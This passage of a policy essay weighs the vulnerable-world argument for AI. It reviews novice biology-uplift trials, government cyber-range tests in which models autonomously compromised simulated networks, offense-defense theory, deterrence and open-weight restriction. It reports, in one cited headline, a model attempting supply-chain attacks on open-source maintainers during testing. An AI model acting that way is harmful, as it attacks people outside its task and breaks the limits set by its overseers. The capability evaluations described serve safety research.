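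Each backup protects against loss but gives thieves another copy to steal. If ten copies each have an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 10 percent. The owner of a seed collection or a vaccine recipe can still keep copies in many places, because a thief could do little harm with them. But every backup of a dangerous virus collection or a dangerous model's weights needs its own guards, and a few well-protected copies are better than many.

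Independent defenses help most when an attacker must get past all of them. If there are ten checks and each misses 5 percent of attacks, the attacker's chance of success is one in ten trillion. If each check instead guards a separate route and the attacker can try all ten, the chance is 40 percent. An order for dangerous genetic material, for example, might have to pass the AI developer's refusals, the DNA supplier's screening and the laboratory's own rules. But if one supplier does not screen, a buyer can order from it and avoid the screening at all the others.

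## What tests show about AI in the hands of individuals

The number of people who hold an AI capability matters only if the capability is dangerous. Premise 1 of the vulnerable-world argument is that some AI capability lets an individual or small group cause mass harm. Testing that whole claim would be unethical, so researchers test parts of it with stand-ins, such as a virus not known to cause disease or a simulated company network. The best recent evidence comes from biology and computer security, and it differs considerably between the two fields.

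### Knowledge, autonomy and uplift

A test can measure what a model knows, what it does unaided, or how much it helps a person. Knowledge tests compare a model's answers with those of experts. Autonomy tests give the model a goal and some tools, and record how far it gets. Uplift is how much using an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Measuring it requires comparing a group of people who have the AI with a group who don't.

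A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. It may answer a virologist's questions correctly, but a novice may not think to ask them or may not notice a wrong answer. A model that completes the whole task on its own can also make the user's skill almost irrelevant, since the user only has to request it.

### Biology on paper

By early 2025, models were beating experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems.

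*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use such knowledge, with eight groups of problems related to biosecurity, all done on paper or on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests, alternating between AI and ordinary internet searches. Another 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer tasks, and most of them completed a single task, either with AI or without it. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

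AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds; accuracy rose about three and a half times. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores, including the virology test, where they scored 27.7 percent to the experts' 22.2. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were failing to get correct answers from the models or were overruling them.

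AI did not help novices on a long virology design task. Those with it scored 53 percent, and those without it scored 58. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the published paper describing the method, which left little to look up. The researchers had also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

The study also raises doubts about safeguards, since 89.6 percent of participants with AI did not mention any difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than a record of what the models refused.

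Models can do some laboratory work with little help. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote scripts for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure. The researchers showed the model any error messages until the script ran, and the robot then assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 made a standard DNA-copying protocol 79 times as efficient. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can begin to operate specialist biological software, which could lower the expertise needed to use it.

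Most such tests are still done outside the laboratory. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) scores models on planning DNA experiments but does not measure whether the plans improve laboratory results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) tests whether models can read messy raw data from routine experiments, a skill novices badly need. OpenAI reports that models still fall short on some of the test's hundred tasks.

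### Biology at the bench

The largest public test of uplift in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off.

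The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. AI seemed to help with some steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of the 22 stages that the researchers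 tracked, except one. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial had only nine completions in total, so it could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, which proved too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. Their predictions were also too high, at 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that the AI of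 mid-2025 did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a modest effect.

Models that outscored virologists gave novices little help. Hong and colleagues suggest this was because novices could not tell good advice from bad, and because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

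Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attribute more of the failure to the models. They reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the correct materials, but many had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked in their final attempt, and 12 people succeeded. On that count, the success rate for the hands-on part was up to 41 percent instead of 21. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes that misled the other participants.

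The 41 percent success rate is probably too high for the whole group, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But if all 60 who requested materials had received good advice and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. Repeating it with 2026 models would be more useful than debating its results further.

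### The steps that still stop people

Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating it as a single obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a long protocol in order and recognize common failures in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

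That may underrate how hard it is to combine the basic skills. In the 2025 trial, 144 of 153 people failed to complete three core tasks that experts had considered feasible, even though they were given a laboratory and materials. But five people succeeded without any AI, so the difficulty does not stop every beginner.

An attacker would face further obstacles that the trial left out, similar to the ones that defeated Aum Shinrikyo. Hong and colleagues had already bought the materials and set up the laboratory, and they simplified some of the work. Participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain everything without alerting a supplier or the police, and could not practice openly.

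An attacker could also spend much longer than the participants, who each had at most 156 hours in the laboratory. In Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, five semi-skilled people work for a year. At 2,000 hours each, that is 10,000 hours, about 64 times one participant's maximum. No public trial has come close to testing that scenario.

Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that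 such assurances might soon be impossible. The paper also reports that OpenAI had earlier found its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models on a test of biological know-how and troubleshooting. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model could add new biological capabilities to those already available.

A developer can say it "cannot rule out" that a model would help an attacker both when the model would help and when it is harmless but the developer lacks a test hard enough to show that. The statement can justify precautions, but it does not show that premise 1 is true.

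### Breaking into networks

Computer security changed much faster, because a model can do all of the work on a computer. RAND, a research organization, first tested whether chatbots from August 2025 helped people with hacking challenges. Participants had eight hours, and some had a technical background. RAND found no statistically significant improvement, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

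In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models act on a computer. Using models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the operator did little except deal with stalled programs. The user no longer had to understand advice or carry it out, a change that a study of uplift from chatbots would have missed.

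These challenges are small compared with a real attack, which may take dozens of steps across many machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out such attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes a human expert an estimated 20 hours to complete. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organizations, became the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

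The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. The AI Security Institute therefore could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

The institute's next range, Zero Energy, addressed part of that doubt. Its network has stronger security controls, and the designers did not plant a way in. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the design went through threat modeling and a security review. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2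 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The table below also includes later attempts on the earlier ranges, from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and the Zero Energy run counts from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
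| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate on this network is very probably above 78 percent. Its success rate on a real network is harder to estimate. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, whereas a company's security team might notice an intruder during an attack that takes five hours or more. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards against hacking, so the result does not show what someone could do with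 the public version.

Results on real products are less one-sided. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model had to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63 percent of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. (GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the ratings are only a rough guide to what a model finds difficult.)

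OpenAI judges that GPT-6 Astra has crossed its highest threshold for cyber risk, which it calls Critical. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. Before the release, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level of capability. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI then released the model as its first to reach the threshold. This determination is stronger than any of the biological ones because OpenAI now says the capability exists. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result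 by telling organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

Tests without safeguards are most relevant to someone who has stolen or downloaded a model. On The Last Ones, downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months, according to AI Security Institute figures reported in The Decoder. A long attempt cost about $46 with the downloadable model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also downloadable. If the same delay applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, anyone could download an equivalent by about the middle of 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and the institute cautioned in an earlier comparison that past delays do not predict whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps in capability.

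### Ease and destructiveness

Whether either capability creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how destructive it is. Cyberattacks are becoming easy enough. If open-weight models reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, an attacker will need only a computer, a few hundred dollars and a target that nobody is watching closely.

It is much more doubtful that cyberattacks could be destructive enough to reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. No publicly known cyberattack has killed anywhere near a million people, and a company whose network fails can usually rebuild it.

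The best argument that cyber harm could go further is that one attacker can run many copies of a model. At $168 each, attacks on 10,000 networks would cost about $1.7 million, if none were harder to attack than Zero Energy. An attacker could launch them all in the same week. If the targets included the electricity, water and payment systems that food supplies depend on, the result might resemble the collapse Manheim describes, with most deaths caused by shortages. The Cooling Tower results suggest that a model could successfully attack industrial systems.

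Still, the attacker would have to keep those systems disabled for months while engineers in many countries worked to restore them. The equipment varies between systems, and operators can run some of it by hand. A very costly cyber disaster is plausible, but the tests don't show that an individual could cause devastation in Bostrom's sense.

A contagious germ, by contrast, spreads by itself, so one release could be enough, but the trials have not shown that AI makes such a germ easy to produce. Even a repeat of the Spanish flu would fall well short of Bostrom's threshold. An attacker would need a worse germ, and would probably not get one by following a known recipe for a known virus. AI that helps skilled biologists design new germs could therefore matter more than AI that helps novices.

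Surveys of experts do not settle the question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about the five years to late 2030. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks above 10 percent, even with practical precautions. But a catastrophe in this survey could mean just over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That death toll is less than a thousandth of Bostrom's threshold, and the financial loss is roughly a thousandth of one year's world output. The category also covers weapons used by governments, so the answers provide little evidence about individuals.

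### What would show that a Type-1 vulnerability had opened

The most informative trial in biology would have small groups without specialist training use a model anyone can obtain to make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous germ from start to finish, including finding the materials and equipping the laboratory. Evaluators would also need separate evidence that the same effort could produce a germ able to kill hundreds of millions of people despite vaccines and quarantine. If a control group without AI did just as well, the vulnerability would still exist, but restricting AI would not remove it.

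Even a low success rate in such a trial could matter. If all of the roughly 8,000 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual tried and 1 percent succeeded, there would be 80 successes, when one might be enough. This calculation overstates the danger, because most of them would never try and many would be less capable than a student volunteer. But even if none of the 77 people with AI had succeeded in 2025, the true success rate could have been as high as 3.8 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which would mean about 300 successes among 8,000 attempts. A trial of that size therefore could not rule out a vulnerability. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger as saying that AI tests in general can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

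To cause devastation through a cyberattack, an unskilled person's AI agent would have to defeat active defenders at many critical systems and do damage that operators could not repair before people ran out of food or water. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests against active defenders, and the AI Security Institute plans ranges with monitoring and real-time response. These tests will give a better idea of how easy such attacks are. To learn how destructive the attacks could be, utilities would have to rehearse losing their computers and measure how long recovery takes. If most could restore service within days, even an attacker who broke in every time would fall far short of causing devastation.

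## When attack is easier than defense

Premise 3 of the vulnerable-world argument is that defenders cannot reliably stop the mass harm that a capability makes possible. If they could, people could tolerate the capability. In a weak sense the premise is true of almost every weapon, including knives, because some harm nearly always gets past a defense. The case for restriction depends on how much harm gets past, and on whether giving everyone the capability, including defenders, increases or reduces that harm.

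### What offense dominance means

A capability is offense-dominant when giving attackers one more unit of it does more harm than giving defenders one more unit prevents. The idea comes from the study of war. In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. If it must spend more, attack has the advantage. With AI, a unit could be a dollar's worth of computing or one user.

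Widening access gives something to both sides. If it adds *a* units to attackers and *d* units to defenders, then for small changes

change in harm ≈ *a* × (harm added per unit of attack) − *d* × (harm prevented per unit of defense)

Harm can therefore fall even when a capability is offense-dominant, if defenders gain sufficiently more of it than attackers do. Harm can also rise when the capability is defense-dominant but defenders make little use of it.

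In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This ratio can favor the attacker even when extra spending on defense would achieve far more than extra spending on attack. Suppose a country spends $9 million on a wall along nine-tenths of its border, and an army costing $1 million walks through the gap. The ratio strongly favors the attacker, but another $1 million of wall would stop the invasion.

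Jervis also asked whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. Bostrom's cold war with trackable submarines is dangerous because of this question of timing, since whoever strikes first wins. Who is ahead today also doesn't determine the balance between attack and defense. A bank's security team may be well ahead of every thief and still see its lead shrink each time both sides get a better tool.

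### How the balance changes as both sides invest

The same technology can favor attackers at one level of investment and defenders at another. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modeled ground invasions and the search for software flaws. In both models, as both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later.

The software model concerns zero days, flaws that attackers know about and the software's developers and users do not. A system has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*, each side searching at random and independently. Defenders fix whatever they find. The expected number of zero days is

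*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

As an illustration, take a system with 1,000 flaws, and let better tools multiply what both sides find by the same factor:

| Effort on both sides | Attackers find | Defenders find | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10 | 200 | 8 |
| Doubled | 20 | 400 | 12 |
| Tripled | 30 | 600 | 12 |
| Quadrupled | 40 | 800 | 8 |
| Five times | 50 | 1,000 | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps attackers. But the number of flaws is finite, so defenders eventually find nearly all of them and leave attackers almost nothing to use.

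Garfinkel and Dafoe name four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, a fully defended point must be nearly safe. Second, with enough investment, the defender must be able to defend every point. Third, until the defender has invested that much, attackers must be able to exploit gaps. Fourth, the attack as a whole must do real damage if it succeeds at any point and fail otherwise.

Missile defense probably does not meet the second condition. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, about one missile in ten gets through. Ten missiles then produce one hit on average, and a thousand produce a hundred, even though the defender still fires one interceptor per missile. Interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough of them to block every path.

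The software model has a weakness too, since it assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into widely used applications. Defenders may therefore never reach the bottom row of the table. But automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders because any flaw that both find gets fixed.

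### Who gains from published knowledge

OpenAI provoked a dispute over publication in 2019 when it delayed releasing the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish software flaws after giving the vendor time to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether those arguments hold in other fields.

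How much publication helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Publication therefore gives the most help to people who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill a Goldilocks zone. Ready-made code extends the zone to people with little skill, and published model weights extend it to people who could not afford to train a model. An AI agent that does the work by itself extends it further.

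Defenders also benefit only from knowledge they would not have discovered on their own. How much they benefit depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to put in place. These conditions are favorable in software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically.

In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have helped defenders even less, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone protect themselves from a nuclear attack.

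Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They argued that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to patch than code. They cited criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. No software update can stop people from recognizing one another by voice. Their framework covers only misuse, so a publication that increases misuse might still be worthwhile for its scientific and economic benefits.

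### Good users against bad ones

Supporters of wide access usually answer that good people with AI will outnumber and outmatch bad people with AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter systems taking down badly behaved ones as police and armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which open AI would take away. LeCun answered that many Americans own very powerful weapons. His example is less reassuring than he intended, because police often arrive after a shooting has begun, and society survives partly because one gunman can kill only a limited number of people.

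The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case on the website of his firm, a16z, in 2023. He conceded that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for cyberdefense, biological defense and finding terrorists.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has given the best version of the argument. In 2024 he wrote that if everyone had similar models, institutions with more computing power could check bad actors with less, as TIME reported. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he argues that a superhuman hacking system would be dangerous if only one person had it but would make everyone safer if all had it. He adds that defenders must always have more resources, and he wants AI companies to give governments early versions of new models so that critical systems can be secured first.

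The zero-day illustration shows how he could be right. When effort has tripled, one more discovery by attackers adds 0.4 of a zero day, while one more by defenders removes only 0.03, so the capability is still offense-dominant. But the number of zero days falls as effort rises further, because defenders make twenty new discoveries for every one attackers make.

For this to work against a particular threat, four things have to be true:

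1. Defenders learn of the threat.
2. They act before the harm is done.
3. They protect every target that matters.
4. A fix exists, and they can afford it.

More computing power helps with some of these more than others. Suppose defenders have a thousand times the attackers' computing power but must divide it evenly among 10,000 different systems. Attackers who concentrate on one system have ten times as much power as its defenders. If all 10,000 run the same software, defenders can pool their effort, find a flaw once and fix it for everyone. The claim about good users is therefore most convincing for widely shared, well-maintained software.

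### Software flaws and the spread of patches

Defenders have become much better at finding flaws. DARPA, the US defense research agency, reported that the AI systems of the finalists in its competition together found 77 percent and patched 61 percent of the flaws that organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code.

The best evidence from real software comes from Project Glasswing. Through this project, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large American firms in spring 2026 for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared thirteen firms that had the model with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones. They took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

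Disclosure could have helped attackers by pointing them to new weaknesses, but Mosk found no sign of this. The share of the firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws. Tripling disclosures would by itself cut the share by two-thirds. The study is therefore good evidence that a burst of defensive discovery did not backfire, and weaker evidence that it made anyone safer.

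It also measured what happens when defenders get a capability that attackers lack, whereas open release gives both sides the capability. Mosk could observe when vendors issued patches but not when users installed them.

Delays after a software flaw is discovered favor attackers. Mosk cites research finding that once someone detects an attack on a previously unknown flaw, the flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34. The gap between those figures implies that a minority of flaws stay open for much longer. Users then have to install the patch. Attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure, and defenders may have only days to respond.

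Some organizations cannot respond that fast. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes underfunded bodies with old systems that face attackers strengthened by AI but cannot adopt AI defenses. The paper makes the same point about countries whose defenders cannot get the best models because of price, poor infrastructure or another state's export rules. Restricting access to models can therefore leave some defenders worse off. Independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos, partly made up for this by moving to neglected code. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' products later reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other vendors' software.

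Experts disagree about which side AI favors overall. Zhang reports that early polling of experts leaned toward attackers, at least in the short term. The position paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) agrees, arguing that current defensive tools can find flaws but struggle to predict how attacks will unfold. By contrast, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes live contests in which AI agents attacked one another while trying to keep their own services running. Even when a defense counted only if the service stayed up, the agents' success rates at defending and at breaking in did not differ significantly. This result does not prove that the rates are equal, and the contests lacked some real-world obstacles to defense, such as old hospital computers that staff are afraid to restart.

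Outside such contests, AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups are already using AI in their operations, according to Bengio and colleagues. But attackers usually must complete a series of steps, and each one gives defenders a chance to notice, provided they are watching. If an intrusion takes 32 steps and defenders have an independent 5 percent chance of spotting each one, they will catch it 81 percent of the time.

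AI will most likely favor attackers for some years against organizations that update slowly, and defenders in the long run wherever software is well maintained. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would correspond to the bottom row of the table. Even then, attackers could fool employees by imitating a familiar voice.

### Germs and the spread of protection

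A pathogen differs from most software attacks because it copies itself, so each day of delay costs more than the last. If infections doubled every five days and nothing slowed them, one case would become a million in 100 days and a billion in 150. (Computer worms also spread by themselves, but engineers can disconnect a network and restore it from backups.)

Biological threats are also harder to detect early. A software company can search its own code for flaws before anyone attacks, but doctors may first learn of a new germ when patients arrive. Preparing in advance would mean guessing which of a vast number of possible germs an attacker will choose. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their condition that defenders can eventually cover every point of attack looks doubtful if every possible germ counts as one.

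Vaccines also have to reach people one at a time. If each infected person would infect *R* others in a population without immunity, an outbreak shrinks once more than 1 − 1/*R* of the population is immune. For *R* = 3, that threshold is 67 percent, so 83 percent of people would have to take a vaccine that makes 80 percent of recipients immune. For *R* = 6, the threshold is 83 percent, which the same vaccine could not reach even if everyone took it.

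More AI for defenders would shorten only part of the delay. Scientists designed some of the Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but the public waited about eleven months for the first doses, and much of the world waited longer. Trials, manufacture and distribution took most of that time. Some germs may have no vaccine to speed up, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still none for HIV.

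Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology than about software. He proposes controls on the production and distribution of dangerous materials, and faster approval of new treatments. Both address real bottlenecks, and controls on materials would make an attack harder without restricting AI. He also suggests that biological attacks have been rare because there is little money in them, but money is irrelevant to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. He would change strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, but Meta could not then recall a model it had already published.

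With contagious germs, then, attackers probably have the advantage once they have a working weapon. This conclusion is based on how epidemics and vaccines work, because there is no data like Mosk's for biology. It is also separate from premise 1. Making a virus is slow physical work, as the 2025 laboratory trial showed, so attackers face bottlenecks too.

### Deterrence instead of defense

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of attack without an adequate defense, yet no nuclear state has used them against another. In a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz drew on this record to argue that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful, because a state that can expect a nuclear reply will not risk an all-out attack. On this view, the threat of retaliation can protect states that cannot block a missile.

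Sagan, who also wrote about the hazards of adding guards, disagreed with Waltz, and the two published their debate as a book in 1995. Sagan argued that the organizations that control nuclear weapons have their own habits and interests. Military officers may favor a preventive war while a rival is still weak. New nuclear states may fail to build forces that can survive a first strike, and accidents happen even in well-run forces. Waltz replied, in effect, that the danger of nuclear weapons makes even flawed governments careful.

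States can be better off when attack has a strong advantage over defense than when it has a moderate one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* analyzes a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. With a moderate attack advantage, keeping the peace takes heavy spending on arms, and any war is large. A strong attack advantage makes war likely but also shorter and cheaper.

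None of this carries over well to individuals, even if Waltz was right about states. A simple model shows why. An attacker who expects a benefit *b*, has a probability *p* of being identified and would lose *L* in retaliation holds back only if

*p* × *L* > *b*

A state that launches missiles is easy to identify and has cities to lose. Someone who releases a germ may leave no trace, which makes *p* small. American investigators took almost seven years to name the man they held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001. For someone who intends to die, *L* is close to zero. It may even be negative for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader wanted an apocalyptic war, since retaliation would help the attacker.

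### Building the defenses first

If neither defense nor deterrence is good enough today, one response is to improve defense before dangerous capabilities spread. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version of this d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) argues that people should advance protective technologies faster than harmful ones, and technologies that spread power faster than those that concentrate it in a small elite. His models are democratic Switzerland and the nearly stateless highlands of Southeast Asia, in contrast to feudal lords in their castles. The signs of progress he lists include open-source vaccines and growing attention to indoor air quality.

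Air filters show the appeal of this approach because they work against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet and protect everyone in a room, including people who would refuse a vaccine. In the earlier example, if filters and masks halved transmission, *R* would fall from 6 to 3, and the 80 percent vaccine could then stop the germ. Filters are also useless as weapons. With enough protections of this kind, developers could publish more powerful biological models at the same risk.

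Defensive technology can sometimes help attackers too. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that attackers can use a published detection system to practice evading it. Grover was an AI system that wrote fake news articles, and Grover's developers found that after their detector filtered its output, the remaining articles were harder to detect. A published detector may therefore help attackers more than a secret one would.

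Someone also has to pay for and install the protections. A building's owner pays for air filters, but much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere whom the occupants would otherwise have infected. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that markets will not supply some kinds of safety and may even oppose them. Filters do not make a release any safer until they are running. Success in one field, such as computer security, also cannot make up for failure in another, such as protection against germs.

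Nielsen agrees with d/acc that the order of inventions matters. Whether a recipe is ruinous can depend on what people have already built. Missiles, for example, are less dangerous if a shield against them already exists. But he also considers "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against whatever else people had developed. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he finds implausible. He takes more seriously the possibility of tiny self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. If a dominant recipe exists, no affordable preparation would make it safe to publish, and people would have to prevent its discovery or keep it from everyone who might use it.

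## Whether to restrict open-weight models before a disaster

Publishing an open-weight model gives its capabilities to everyone, permanently. The case for restricting such models in advance rests mainly on two premises of the vulnerable-world argument. Premise 4 is that wider access adds more risk from dangerous holders than protection against them. Premise 5 is that the loss cannot be undone, so society gets no chance to learn from it. Opponents of restriction answer premise 4 by arguing that restriction mostly delays defenders, because determined attackers find another route, and premise 5 by arguing that society can wait for a small disaster and act then.

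### The leading models and their lag

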